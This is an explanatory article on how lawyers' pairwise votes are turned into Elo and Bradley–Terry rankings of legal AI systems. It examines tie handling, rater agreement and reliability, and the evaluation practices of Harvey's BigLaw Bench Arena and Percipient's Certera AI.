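# How Lawyers' Pairwise Preferences Are Used to Rank Legal AI Systems

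## How paired comparisons become a ranking

Legal AI systems draft, review, summarise and research legal documents, and most are built on large language models. Some are general-purpose chatbots; others are products that companies such as Harvey sell to law firms. To find out which system does better work, developers and buyers can show a lawyer two systems' answers to the same task and ask which is better. Each answer the lawyer gives is a pairwise judgment, and judgments from many lawyers on many tasks can be combined into a ranking. The technique dates from 1920s psychology, and education researchers have used it for years to grade essays. In 2024, the Stanford researchers Ranjan and Ma made an early case for applying it to legal AI in *Motivations for Reframing Large Language Model Benchmarking for Legal Applications*, arguing that lawyers' preferences capture more of what makes legal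 work good than existing tests do.

Those tests mostly had an answer key. Whether a contract contains a particular clause has a right answer, and a computer can grade thousands of such questions in minutes. But much of what clients pay for is work product, such as a memo, a brief (the written argument that a party files with a court), a redrafted clause, or a checklist for closing a deal, and these have no single right answer. Two opposing briefs on the same motion can both be excellent, even though the judge can only grant or deny the motion.

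The result in court does not settle which brief was better. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of summary judgment, where a party asks the judge to decide a case without a trial. A strong brief may lose because the facts are bad or the judge is unsympathetic, and a weak one may win because the law plainly favours that side. Asking lawyers to pick out the winning party's brief would therefore largely test how well they recognise a strong case. Lawyers also disagree with one another. Ranjan and Ma cite earlier work in which even senior attorneys rarely reached the same conclusions, and they regard this variety as part of what a client pays for.

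### Scoring one answer or choosing between two

Without an answer key, an evaluator can still score a single answer with a rubric, a list of criteria written in advance, each worth points. BigLaw Bench, Harvey's collection of law-firm tasks, uses rubrics. As Yang and colleagues describe it, legal experts wrote a separate rubric for each task, with points for elements of structure, style and substance and deductions for faults such as irrelevant material or hallucinations (facts or sources the model made up). A rubric shows where each point came from, and an evaluator can reuse it when the next model comes out.

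Rubric scoring requires someone to know beforehand what a good answer will contain. A rubric for a brief can award a point for citing the controlling case, but it is much less able to score an argument that the rubric's author never thought of, or the order in which a good advocate introduces unfavorable facts. Raters are also prone to halo effects, where their general impression of the document affects their score for each criterion. Ranjan and Ma add that the weights in BigLaw Bench look arbitrary, since style and structure count for much less than whether particular facts appear.

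In a pairwise comparison, the lawyer reads both answers and picks one on whatever grounds a lawyer would use in practice, without needing a list of criteria. This also removes the problem of some graders being stricter than others, since a harsh grader and a lenient one can give the same two memos very different scores and still prefer the same memo. However, a vote alone doesn't record the lawyer's reasons, so nobody can later tell whether the winner had the better analysis or the tidier headings. The winning answer may also be unfit to send to a client, because it only had to be better than the other one.

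Advocates of comparison usually also claim that people are better at telling two things apart than at scoring either one. Yang and colleagues trace this observation to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who published on the subject in 1927, but his *A Law of Comparative Judgment* actually sets out a way of measuring. A person asked several times which of two handwriting specimens is better will sometimes change their answer. Thurstone used the frequency of each answer to measure the distance between specimens. Specimens that split the judgments 55 to 45 lie close together on a scale of excellence, and specimens that split them 95 to 5 lie far apart. The scale needs no outside standard. A companion paper, *Three Psychophysical Laws*, states that such judgments have no objective criterion of correctness, and that the proportions are only proportions of similar judgments. The method therefore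 suits legal work, but for the same reason it cannot show that the majority of lawyers is right.

The claim that people compare better than they score has less evidence behind it than its popularity suggests. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022), in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, found that researchers who repeat the claim seldom cite anything beyond Thurstone and a later psychologist, Donald Laming. Laming held that all judgments are comparisons, but he added that they are "little better than ordinal". Thurstone worked with things a person can take in almost at a glance, like handwriting or a short statement. Someone comparing two long scripts has to remember the first while reading the second, and may end up judging each against a private standard instead. This problem is surely worse with two ten-page memos, so the case for pairwise judgments in law has to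 rest on experiments with legal documents, of which JudgmentBench is the most direct.

### Decisions that shape the votes

Anyone who sets up a comparison study has to decide who votes. Ranjan and Ma wanted senior practitioners, while an open website accepts anyone who visits. Kelly and colleagues complain that authors in the educational literature constantly appeal to "experts" but hardly ever define what an expert is. For legal AI, the choice involves voters' jobs as well as their seniority. A litigation partner, a contracts specialist and an in-house counsel who has to act on a memo the same day may want different things from it.

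Designers also have to choose which answers to pair. Ten systems make 45 possible match-ups, which over a hundred tasks comes to 4,500 pairs of documents. That is far more than lawyers will read, so designers take a sample. Some draw pairs at random. Others choose adaptively, using the votes so far to find pairs that are likely to be informative, usually closely matched ones. Arena (2026), the public site where visitors vote on general-purpose chatbots, samples models roughly evenly but shows new and leading ones more often, then reweights the votes so that the uneven sampling does not distort the scores.

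Blinding means hiding which system or person produced each answer. Without it, lawyers may vote based on their opinion of a brand. Even with names removed, a lawyer who uses a product every day may recognise its layout. Evaluators also randomise which answer appears on the left, because some readers may favour whichever answer they read first. If system A's answers always appeared on the left, it would gain extra votes from this bias. Random placement splits those votes between the systems, so the bias moves every result slightly towards 50–50 without favouring either system.

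Designers must also decide what to do when a lawyer sees no difference. They can force a choice or let the lawyer record no preference, as Harvey's own voting system does, according to de la Roche's *Introducing BigLaw Bench: Arena* (2025). If they allow ties, they must decide how to count them. A common shortcut is to treat each tie as half a win for each side. If 100 votes split into 50 for A, 30 for B and 20 ties, this gives A a win rate of 60%, while discarding the ties gives 62.5%. The order of the two systems stays the same, but the gap between them changes. More elaborate models treat a tie as a third outcome, which becomes more likely as two competitors get closer in strength. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried the two standard versions on votes from Chatbot Arena (now Arena) and found errors above 10% in fitting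 the ties. They got a much better fit by letting the tendency to tie vary from pair to pair.

Finally, a study can ask for written reasons, as both Harvey's system and the scheme that Ranjan and Ma proposed do. This slows the lawyers down, but it recovers some of the information missing from a bare vote, such as whether they chose an answer for its treatment of the statute or for its bullet points.

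### From votes to strengths

The simplest summary of the votes is each system's win rate, the share of its comparisons that it wins. This works well when every system has met every other equally often. When they have not, a mediocre system that happened to meet weak opponents can come out ahead of a good one that met strong opponents. The usual remedy is the Bradley–Terry model. According to Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo first wrote it down in the 1920s for chess, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. It gives each competitor one positive number, its strength, written π. The probability that a voter prefers A to B is then

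$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{\pi_A}{\pi_A + \pi_B}.$$

If A has strength 3 and B has strength 2, A should win three votes in five. A's odds of beating B are the ratio of their strengths, 3 to 2, or 1.5. Multiplying A's odds against B by B's odds against C therefore gives A's odds against C.

Suppose lawyers prefer A to B in 60% of votes, and B to C in 60%, and nobody has yet compared A with C. The odds are 1.5 at each step, so the odds of A against C should be 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. Converting back to a probability, 2.25 / 3.25 is about 0.69. The model therefore predicts that A will beat C in about 69% of votes. (Adding the two ten-point leads together would have suggested 70%, which is close here, but the shortcut fails for larger leads: two steps of 80% would give 110%, where the model gives 94%.)

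Strengths that multiply are awkward to read, so most leaderboards convert them to the Elo scale familiar from chess, on which they add:

$$R = 400 \log_{10} \pi + \text{constant}, \qquad P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

Each 60% step in the example is worth 400 × log₁₀ 1.5, or about 70 points, and A's lead over C is about 141 points. The constant 400 is arbitrary. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, from LMArena (now Arena), calls the move to a chess-like range "purely cosmetic". An Elo score of 1,200 has meaning only in relation to the other competitors' scores.

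| Lead in Elo points | Share of votes the leader should win |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 35 | 55% |
| 70 | 60% |
| 141 | 69% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

Leads that look large on a leaderboard can be modest in practice. A system 35 points ahead still loses 45 votes in every 100.

A computer estimates the systems' strengths by finding the values that make the observed votes most probable. With these values, each system's predicted number of wins against the opponents it faced equals the number it actually won. Some voting platforms instead adjust the scores after every vote, as chess organisations do after games. In education, *Comparative judgement without the fancy statistics* (Jones, 2025) reanalysed published studies using raw scores in place of fitted ones and found that reliability and validity suffered in about one case in five. Fitting a model is useful mainly when the schedule of comparisons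 is uneven, as it nearly always is on a live voting site where new systems keep arriving.

Every score also has sampling error, which a ranking alone doesn't show. If 100 independent votes split 60 to 40, the 95% interval for the leader's true share runs from about 50% to about 70%. That is an Elo lead of between almost zero and about 145 points.

### What the model takes for granted

Describing each competitor with one number is a strong assumption. In the example of A, B and C, if lawyers also compared A with C 100 times, their votes might split 50–50 where the model predicted 69–31. With 100 votes on each of the three pairs, the best-fitting strengths would be a compromise, predicting that A beats B in 53% of votes instead of the actual 60%, and that A beats C in 57% instead of the actual 50%. The gaps between neighbours would shrink from 70 Elo points to about 23. The published table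 would still rank the systems A, B, C, and readers could not tell from it that the strengths fit none of the three match-ups well.

Something like this can easily happen in law because legal tasks differ so much. Suppose lawyers prefer A's contract drafting to B's in 70% of votes but A's litigation work in only 40%. If half the votes concern contracts, A wins 55% overall. With no change to either system, A wins 64% if four votes in five concern contracts, but only 46% if one in five does, which puts it below B. Certera AI, Percipient's voting platform for legal AI, started with a single Elo ranking across all types of legal work, as LawSites reported in *Percipient Launches Certera AI, a Blind Head-to-Head Testing Ground for Legal AI* (2026), though Percipient was already working on a way to rank models by context.

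The standard model also treats votes as independent. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, points out that this is doubtful when the same person makes several comparisons, as nearly always happens in legal studies. For example, a lawyer who likes short answers will favor them in every comparison. Suppose ten lawyers compare A with B on thirty tasks each, and the votes of any one lawyer have a correlation of 0.1. The 300 votes then carry about as much information as 77 independent ones, and the correct margin of error is about twice as wide as one that assumes independence. Adding lawyers helps more than asking the same lawyers for more votes. Thurstone saw a related danger in pooling different people's judgments, which he thought safe provided the group was not "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features of the specimens.

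The scores are relative, so adding 100 points to every system's score would not change any prediction. Cattelan notes that two judges can produce identical preferences even when one likes every item and the other dislikes them all. A law firm therefore cannot tell from a first-place ranking whether a system is good enough to use. For the same reason, analysts cannot merge two separate studies unless at least one competitor appears in both. Without one, they cannot compare a vendor's score of 1,100 on one leaderboard with a rival's 1,050 on another.

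### Measuring how far lawyers agree

A ranking averages over people, so readers may ask how similar their votes were. Suppose lawyers P and Q judge the same ten pairs of answers, each with one answer from system X and one from system Y. Both choose X in five pairs and Y in two. In two more pairs, P chooses X and Q chooses Y, and in the last pair, P chooses Y and Q chooses X. Their raw agreement, the share of pairs in which they make the same choice, is 7 out of 10, or 70%.

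Some of that would have happened anyway. P chose X seven times and Q chose it six times. Two people voting at random at those rates would both pick X with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 and both pick Y with probability 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, so they would agree 54% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the raters filled:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.70 - 0.54}{1 - 0.54} \approx 0.35.$$

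A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would give, and a negative value is worse than chance.

Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement and pools the votes. P and Q cast twenty votes between them, thirteen for X and seven for Y. Two votes drawn at random from that pool would differ with probability 2 × 13 × 7 / (20 × 19), about 0.48. The lawyers disagreed on 30% of the pairs, so alpha is 1 − 0.30/0.48, or about 0.37. The two statistics are usually close, as they are here. Alpha also works with any number of raters and with missing data, which is useful in practice when each lawyer has seen only some of the pairs.

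Raw agreement and kappa can both mislead when one system is far ahead. If lawyers P and Q both choose system X in seven of ten pairs, P alone chooses it in two others, and Q alone chooses it in one, raw agreement is still 70%. But chance agreement is now 74%, so kappa falls to about −0.15. Kappa also depends on whether the analyst codes each vote by system or by side of the screen. With random placement, each side wins about half the time regardless of how good the systems are, so chance agreement is about 50%, and 70% raw agreement gives a kappa of about 0.4. A published kappa is hard to interpret without knowing which coding the researchers used.

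A ranking can be reliable even when lawyers often disagree. If lawyers prefer A to B with probability 0.6 on every task, two of them chosen at random will agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), barely above the 50% expected by chance. With enough independent votes, the ranking will still correctly put A ahead. Most of the evidence on how reliable such rankings are comes from schools.

### What essay grading says about reliability

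Education researchers usually report a figure called scale separation reliability. It estimates how much of the spread in the fitted scores reflects real differences between the items and how much is error:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{SD^2 - MSE}{SD^2},$$

where SD is the standard deviation of the scores and MSE is the average of their squared standard errors. Values run from 0 to 1. In the exercises that Kelly and colleagues survey, it ranged from .73 to .99, higher than marking with a rubric typically achieves, at least for essays. Part of the explanation is just effort. Many people look at each script in a comparison exercise, while a conventional marker's score may get one second look or none.

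The number of comparisons needed depends on how reliable the ranking must be. In *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement*, Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues (2019) examined 49 assessments and concluded that each piece of work needs 10 to 14 comparisons for a reliability of .70, and 26 to 37 for .90. In *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025) reanalysed the original votes from 101 judging sessions, about three quarters of them in education. Aiming for a reliability of .80, they recommend collecting ten times as many comparisons in total as there are items. Each item then appears in about twenty comparisons, because every comparison involves two items. For thirty essays, their recommendation comes to 300 comparisons, while the earlier study's figures for a reliability of .90 come to between 390 and 555.

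As a tougher check, Kinnear and colleagues also split the judges of each session at random into two groups, fitted the model to each group's votes, and correlated the two sets of scores. The median correlation was .79, compared with a median of .91 for the usual statistic. Part of that gap arises because each half has only half the votes. But the gap could be much wider in single sessions. In one with nine novice judges, the usual statistic was .76 and the split-half correlation only .26. Adaptive pairing inflates the usual statistic. Among sessions with fewer than 52 comparisons per item, it averaged .92 in the adaptive sessions and .85 in the others.

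These thresholds do not carry over directly to legal AI. In a school exercise, the items are the essays, typically a few dozen of very mixed quality. A legal leaderboard may rank only five systems, each of which produces a different document for every task, so it needs a good range of tasks as well as enough votes. Under the formula, reliability also rises with the spread of the scores. With a mean squared error of 0.4, reliability is .90 if the scores have a standard deviation of 2, but only .60 if the standard deviation is 1. Leading AI systems built on similar models may well have scores that close together.

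Differences in taste matter too. Three of the sessions that Kinnear and colleagues analysed had more than 100 comparisons per item and still fell short of .80. In those sessions, ordinary consumers compared cold-brew coffees, ice creams and pizzas.

Even a highly reliable ranking reflects the preferences of the particular people who voted. Kelly and colleagues describe a study in which school students and their teachers separately compared written accounts of a chemistry experiment. Both groups produced very reliable scales (.893 for the students and .874 for the teachers), but the students had rewarded factual recall, while the teachers had rewarded scientific explanation. Similarly, a panel of law-firm partners and a panel of their clients could each be just as consistent and still rank the same AI systems differently.

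## Harvey's BigLaw Bench Arena

Every month Harvey asks lawyers to compare its systems' answers with those of rival models. It made this process public in November 2025 as BigLaw Bench Arena, modelled on the public site where visitors vote on chatbots. Harvey uses the results to choose which AI models to build its products on, and cites the results as evidence that lawyers prefer its assistant to general-purpose models.

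### How Harvey collects the votes

A run usually has between five and ten competitors, according to de la Roche, an applied legal researcher at Harvey. The competitors include general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Claude, unreleased Harvey prototypes, and sometimes humans. Each competitor answers hundreds of tasks, which come from Harvey's lawyers and clients. Harvey pairs each answer with every other answer to the same task. Between three and ten lawyers read each pair, pick the better answer or record no preference, and explain why. Harvey collects tens of thousands of votes a month.

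It needs so many votes because every system is compared with every other on every task. In de la Roche's example, five lawyers compare five competitors on 100 tasks. Five competitors make 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 match-ups, so 100 tasks produce 1,000 pairs of answers. Each lawyer votes on every pair, for a total of 5,000 votes. At five minutes a pair, this would take each lawyer about 83 hours. With ten competitors, the same plan would require 22,500 votes.

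This schedule requires many comparisons, but every pair of systems meets equally often, so no system can gain from meeting weak opponents. The 5,000 votes contain less information than 5,000 separate judgments would, because a lawyer who judges all ten pairs for a task reads the same five answers four times each and will probably settle on an order after the first few pairs. In that case, the votes are closer to 500 rankings of five answers.

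De la Roche does not say whether the lawyers know which system wrote which answer. Harvey's *Scaling AI Evaluation Through Expertise* (2025) describes earlier tests in which experts chose between two anonymised answers shown in random order. Experts also rated single answers from 1 to 7 in a separate exercise. Harvey may well have kept the anonymity and random order for BigLaw Bench Arena.

### The September 2025 scores

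De la Roche published one set of results in enough detail to check. It comes from a September 2025 run and covers four unnamed systems. Harvey's Elo scores were 1500 for D, 1469 for C, 1467 for A and 1294 for B. A's lead over B is therefore 173 points, which implies that lawyers should prefer A in

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-173/400}} \approx 73.0\%$$

of votes. They actually preferred it in 79.3%. The table makes the same comparison for all six match-ups, with the winner first.

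| Match-up | Winner's share of votes | Lead in Elo points | Share the scores imply | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A v. B | 79.3% | 173 | 73.0% | +6 |
| C v. A | 57.3% | 2 | 50.3% | +7 |
| D v. A | 54.0% | 33 | 54.7% | −1 |
| C v. B | 70.3% | 175 | 73.3% | −3 |
| D v. B | 73.9% | 206 | 76.6% | −3 |
| D v. C | 57.4% | 31 | 54.4% | +3 |

The head-to-head votes and the published scores differ most for C and A. C won 57.3% of votes against A, which alone would correspond to a lead of about 51 points, but the published lead is two. The lead is smaller because A did better than C against the other two systems, winning 79% of votes against B to C's 70%, and 46% against D to C's 43%. Averaged over their three opponents, C won 56.7% of votes and A won 56.0%, so the scores put them almost level. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the six percentages, weighted equally, gives scores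 of 1500, 1472, 1468 and 1294, all within three points of Harvey's figures.

De la Roche cautiously concludes from the scores that B is best avoided, A and C are too close to call, and D's advantage is slight. These conclusions seem right. But someone choosing only between A and C might prefer to rely on the direct votes, and whether they should depends on why the votes and the scores differ.

The gap between C's share against A (57.29% before rounding) and the 50.3% that the scores imply could be due to chance, depending on the number of votes. That share could come from 55 votes out of 96 or 550 out of 960. With 96 independent votes, the 95% interval runs from about 47% to 67%, which includes 50.3%. With 960, it runs from 54% to 60%, which excludes 50.3%. For the table as a whole, chance would produce a fit this poor about one time in six if each match-up had 100 independent votes, but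 only about once in 100,000 times if each had 500.

The other possibility is that a system's strength depends on its opponent. Suppose B's answers often lack sources, A cites sources especially carefully, and C writes better than A but is only slightly better than B at sourcing. Lawyers might then prefer A to B by a wide margin, C to B by a smaller one, and still prefer C to A. The Bradley–Terry model cannot fit this pattern exactly because it has fewer numbers to adjust than there are match-ups, as *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains. With four systems, it has three differences in strength to fit six probabilities.

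Such departures from the model are common. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) tested it on eight sets of results, including chess, tennis and votes from Chatbot Arena, and rejected it on all eight. They also found that Elo scores predicted Chatbot Arena votes slightly better than a method that tracked a separate win rate for every pair of AI models. Elo fit the data less closely, but it had fewer quantities to estimate. So even if the September gaps are partly real, the scores may still predict lawyers' votes reasonably well.

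Harvey has not published the vote counts that would help settle the matter. Readers cannot assume 500 votes per match-up, as in de la Roche's example, because every percentage would then be a multiple of 0.2 (or of 0.1 if ties count as half a win), and none of the published percentages is. Other projects do report their uncertainty. For example, *MedArena* (2026), a comparison in which clinicians vote on chatbots' answers, gives a 95% interval for each rating, calculated by repeatedly resampling the votes.

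### Margin of victory and the reasons for a vote

De la Roche thinks Elo's most important limit is that it ignores the margin of victory. A lawyer's vote counts the same whether one memo was slightly clearer or the other missed a filing deadline. If a system wins seven comparisons in ten on clarity and loses the other three because it invented a case, it leads by about 147 points, even though most law firms would prefer its opponent.

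Harvey has since offered a rule of thumb that partly blurs the difference between how often lawyers prefer a system and how strongly they prefer it. According to Harvey's *How We Use ELO Scores to Build Better Legal AI* (2026), users routinely report that a system with a 150- to 200-point lead feels clearly better for their work, that smaller gaps are "qualitatively neutral", and that systems about 400 points apart feel fundamentally different. Harvey may have seen this pattern in its own products, but it has published no data on it, and the pattern does not follow from the Elo formula. Under that formula, a 400-point lead means that lawyers prefer one system in ten out of eleven comparisons, but their preference could be slight each time.

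Harvey's researchers label each of the lawyers' written reasons with one or more "preference drivers": Alignment, Trust, Presentation, Intelligence and, for a small remainder, Other. In de la Roche's example, a lawyer likes an answer because its citations made the reasoning easy to check, and also likes its bold headers. The researchers would label this reason with Trust as the strongest driver, and also with Presentation. Intelligence covers the depth and nuance of the legal analysis, and Alignment is presumably about how well the answer fits the request. They then count how often each system wins and loses on each driver.

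A system can do well on one driver and still lose overall. Deep Research models, which run many searches and then write a long report, routinely scored high on Intelligence because their answers were so detailed, but they usually lost the vote. In a later Harvey test with Australian lawyers, OpenAI's Deep Research came last of five systems, 367 points behind Harvey's. A lawyer might admire a long analysis but vote for a shorter answer. A lawyer who needs exhaustive research, though, might want a system that ranks low.

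The quality of these labels depends on the reasons lawyers write down and the judgment of the Harvey staff who code them. Harvey has not reported how often two coders would choose the same label for the same comment. Readers also can't tell from a label whether a lawyer who praised an answer's citations opened any of them.

### How Harvey uses the scores

According to Harvey's February 2026 post, the company hired local lawyers to compare systems when it built a research tool for Australian law, and found that they preferred accurate, usable answers drawn from primary sources. In Austria, the comparisons showed that models often applied German law to questions Austrian lawyers had written in German, even when the models could search the web. Harvey's version with Austrian sources scored 219 points above its version with ordinary web search, a lead that reflects this serious legal error as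 well as the lawyers' taste.

The comparisons have also produced unfavourable results for Harvey. In late 2025 it tested its tool for searching EDGAR, the US securities regulator's database of company filings. The tool scored 1500 and GPT-5 with ordinary web search scored 1488, which implies that lawyers would prefer Harvey's tool less than 52% of the time. Short answers that lawyers had written from primary sources scored 1651. Harvey rebuilt the tool using these answers as its target, and it then scored 1695 against 1689 for the lawyers' answers. The six-point lead is effectively a tie, but it is a large improvement on the earlier 151-point deficit. Harvey says only that it used "dozens" of questions and does not say whether the second test used new ones. If it used the same ones, some of the gain may come from tuning the tool to those questions.

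In September 2025, Harvey's researchers built competing versions of Vault, the company's tool for extracting information from large sets of documents into a table. They measured each version's speed and the validity of its citations, as well as lawyers' preferences.

| Version (underlying model) | Elo score | Valid citations | Seconds to fill 50 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (GPT-4.1-mini) | 1603 | 62% | 17.4 |
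| B (GPT-5) | 1549 | 97% | 11.3 |
| C (Sonnet 4) | 1538 | 89% | 16.3 |
| Existing version | 1500 | 92% | 23.9 |
| D (GPT-5-mini) | 1454 | 92% | 14.0 |

The version that lawyers liked best had by far the worst citations, with more than a third invalid. Harvey attributes that version's popularity to its clear, compelling answers. A company that went by votes alone would have released it. Version B was the only one to beat the existing version on all three measures, but its lead in preference was just 49 points, which by Harvey's rule of thumb is too small for most customers to notice. The case for B therefore rests mainly on its citations and speed.

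### The claim that lawyers prefer Harvey 70% of the time

De la Roche reported in November 2025 that lawyers preferred Harvey's assistant to Claude 4.5 in 70% of cases when the assistant ran mainly on GPT-5. An older version, running mainly on GPT-4.1, beat Claude 4.5 slightly more than 59% of the time. By February 2026, Harvey was claiming more broadly that its assistant's Elo scores suggest lawyers prefer it to "generic foundation models" more than 70% of the time.

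In the February post, Harvey lists a "preference rate" beside each rival's score. Each rate equals, to two decimal places, what the Elo formula gives for the two scores. The rates are therefore predictions from the model and need not match the share of lawyers' votes. In the September run, such predictions were off by as much as seven points.

Ties make the figure harder to interpret. The two sides' shares in each September match-up add up to 100%, so Harvey must have either dropped the "no preference" votes or split them between the systems, as *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) does. If a fifth of comparisons were ties, for example, a reported 70% would mean that lawyers chose Harvey's answer in 60% of all comparisons if Harvey split the ties, or 56% if it dropped them.

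The choice of opponent can matter even more. In the Australian test, GPT-5 scored 1333 at its high reasoning setting and 1154 with reasoning switched off. Harvey could say that lawyers would prefer its system to GPT-5 72% or 88% of the time, depending on a setting it controlled. To its credit, Harvey published both. But its published results include no product from a competing legal AI company, so a firm choosing between Harvey and another specialised product learns almost nothing from them.

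Harvey also chooses the tasks and recruits the lawyers. Tasks from its staff and clients are likely to be realistic, but also likely to be the kind of work Harvey designed its products for. At least three lawyers vote on each pair, so Harvey could calculate how often they agree, but it has published neither agreement figures nor margins of error for its scores.

Harvey has a lot of money at stake in how these results look. Ambrogi (2026), in *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation*, reports that it has more than 3,000 customers and over $400 million in annual recurring revenue. Pereyra (2025), who works at Harvey, warns in *A Framework for Domain-Specific Evaluations* that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target, and notes that three well-known tests of AI on professional work did not all rank the same model first. Pereyra concludes that a busy associate can't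 use any of them to choose a model, and suggests using Harvey.

These concerns don't show that the 70% figure is wrong. A specialised product with legal sources and tools ought to beat a bare chatbot on legal questions, and Harvey would mainly harm itself by misleading its own engineers. Its comparisons between versions of its own products are probably the most trustworthy, because it has little reason to favour one version over another. Its comparisons with outside models are more open to bias, because Harvey chooses the tasks, lawyers and rivals, and benefits if its product wins.

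A buyer can avoid much of this conflict by running its own comparison. The London law firm Charles Russell Speechlys had 46 lawyers, from trainees to partners, give the same tasks to five AI products over two weeks, according to Legal Futures' *City firm outlines how it chose AI after head-to-head challenge*. The tasks came from the firm's own non-confidential casework, so the results were directly relevant to the work it wanted a tool for.

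### Results from 2026

The detailed scores in the February 2026 post come from studies that Harvey ran between September and December 2025. Between that post and the end of August, Harvey's blog listed no other post devoted to BigLaw Bench Arena or Elo scores. In April, Harvey's *Rebuilding the Review Algorithm to Increase Accuracy and Speed* reported one more preference test. Contract attorneys compared the old and new versions of Harvey's review tables, which extract answers from large sets of documents. They preferred the new version "four times more", and seven times more for credit agreements and trial exhibits. If "four times more" means four votes to one, the new version had a win rate of 80%, or a lead of about 241 Elo points.

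The attorneys preferred answers mainly for their analytical depth, and consistently favoured those that showed their reasoning. The new version displays its reasoning in a separate field, which the old one lacked, so blinding the comparison would have been difficult. As with Vault, Harvey considered other factors besides the votes, in this case speed, the reliability of citations, and how often the system failed to return an answer.

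Harvey puts more weight on rubrics when comparing the underlying models. *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026) calls the original rubric-based test the most accurate measure of models' capabilities that Harvey has found, although leading models' scores on it had risen from about 60% to 90%. The expansion it announced consists of new benchmarks for legal research and for different countries and practice areas.

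In August 2026, Harvey introduced Tenet, its first model made by further training an open-weight model (one that others can download and modify). During training, an AI judge scored Tenet's work against expert-written rubrics. Harvey then reported Tenet's results on rubric-graded tasks and tests of legal knowledge, comparing it with models much newer than those in the 70% claim. Those scores measure how much of the required content Tenet's work contains, but not whether a lawyer would prefer it to a rival's.

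## Certera AI and open voting by lawyers

Harvey recruits its own voters and keeps their votes private. In July 2026, Percipient, which sells contract review and other outsourced legal work, opened a public alternative called Certera AI. A user types in a legal question and can attach a contract or other document. Two AI models then answer side by side. The user votes for one answer, or marks both as good or both as bad, and Certera then reveals which model wrote each answer.

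The lawyer and journalist Bob Ambrogi, who tried the site for LawNext, reports that it launched with 55 models from American, Chinese and open-source developers. All are general-purpose models, and Certera sends them each question without added instructions, so the votes compare the models themselves, not the legal products that companies build on them. Percipient's founder, Chad Main, hopes that legal AI vendors will connect their own products later.

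Main complains that nobody knows who is asking the questions on general voting sites. Certera therefore asks attorneys for their bar numbers, and Percipient checks each registration by hand. Law students and other legal professionals can also join, so the voters are a much broader group than the senior practitioners Ranjan and Ma had in mind.

Checking voters' credentials does not ensure that they can judge the answers. In Ambrogi's first test, one model froze and the other confidently relied on an irrelevant statute, which a lawyer unfamiliar with the area could easily have missed. For the second, he chose a Massachusetts question he knew well. Both models answered correctly, and he voted for Claude Fable 5 over a beta version of Grok 4.20 because its analysis was more detailed. The questions users submit may also differ from those in paid work, since Main warns users not to enter sensitive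 client information, even though Certera offers to strip out names and tax numbers.

The "both bad" button lets voters record that neither answer was good enough. Elo scoring loses this information because it has to count both "both bad" and "both good" as ties. It would be useful for Percipient to publish the "both bad" votes separately.

At launch, the public leaderboard showed no rankings yet. In a preview that Main gave Ambrogi, OpenAI's new GPT-5.6 ranked first, and the Chinese Qwen and GLM models did surprisingly well. Main called these results preliminary. Press coverage of Certera seems to have ended with the launch, so it is unclear how many lawyers have voted since. The preview is also out of date, because by 22 November Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon led the general text ranking published by Arena (2026).

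### Seeding the ranking with right answers

A new voting site has few votes, so its early rankings are unstable. To steady them, Percipient added results from public data sets: yes-or-no questions about case law, citation checks and bar exam questions. A computer can check the answers, so Percipient could generate many results without waiting for lawyers to vote.

Combining such results with lawyers' votes is a problem because the results measure correctness and the votes measure preference. Suppose model A gets 90% of the checkable questions right and model B gets 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Only A is right on 18% of questions, and only B is right on 8%. If only these questions are counted, A wins 69% of them. Now suppose lawyers prefer B in 60% of their votes because its advice is easier to use. With 300 seeded results and 100 lawyers' votes, A wins 62% of the total and leads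 by about 84 Elo points. Once lawyers have cast 900 votes, B leads by about 19 points, even though neither the models nor the lawyers' opinions have changed.

Including accuracy somewhere is reasonable, since Main worries that voters may reward a "prettier" answer over a more accurate one. But a single score cannot show how much of a model's lead comes from correct answers and how much from lawyers' votes. Reporting them in separate columns would avoid this problem. LawNext does not explain how Certera turns a checked answer into a win or how much weight it gives the seeded results, whose influence also depends on how Certera calculates its scores.

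### Updating the scores after each vote

The traditional Elo method changes two competitors' scores every time they meet. If A meets B, A's new score is

$$R_A' = R_A + K(S_A - E_A),$$

where S is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a tie, and E is the probability of winning that the Elo formula gave A beforehand. B loses whatever A gains. The K-factor sets the size of the step.

Suppose A has 1470 points and B has 1540. The formula gives A a 40% chance of winning the vote. If K is 20 and A wins, A gains 20 × (1 − 0.40) = 12 points, which moves the scores to 1482 and 1528. If B wins, B gains only 8 points, because it had a 60% chance of winning.

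The order of the votes matters in this method, for example when two models, A and B, start level, A wins the first five votes, and B wins the next five.

| K-factor | A's lead after its five wins | A's lead after B's five wins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | −1 |
| 20 | 89 | −23 |
| 40 | 160 | −71 |

A and B each win five times, but B finishes ahead because its wins came later. If B had won the first five, A would have finished ahead by the same amount. If the wins alternate, starting with A, B's final lead at K = 20 is only about five points.

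Giving recent results more weight makes sense in chess because players improve and decline. A released AI model normally stays the same, so a vote from March is as informative as one from June. Yet with K at 20, an early lead loses half its influence after about a dozen more votes between the same two models. The effect of Certera's seeded results could therefore soon fade if it entered them first and then updated the scores after each vote, but they will continue to count if it recalculates the scores from the full record every evening. LawNext reports the nightly update but not which method Certera uses.

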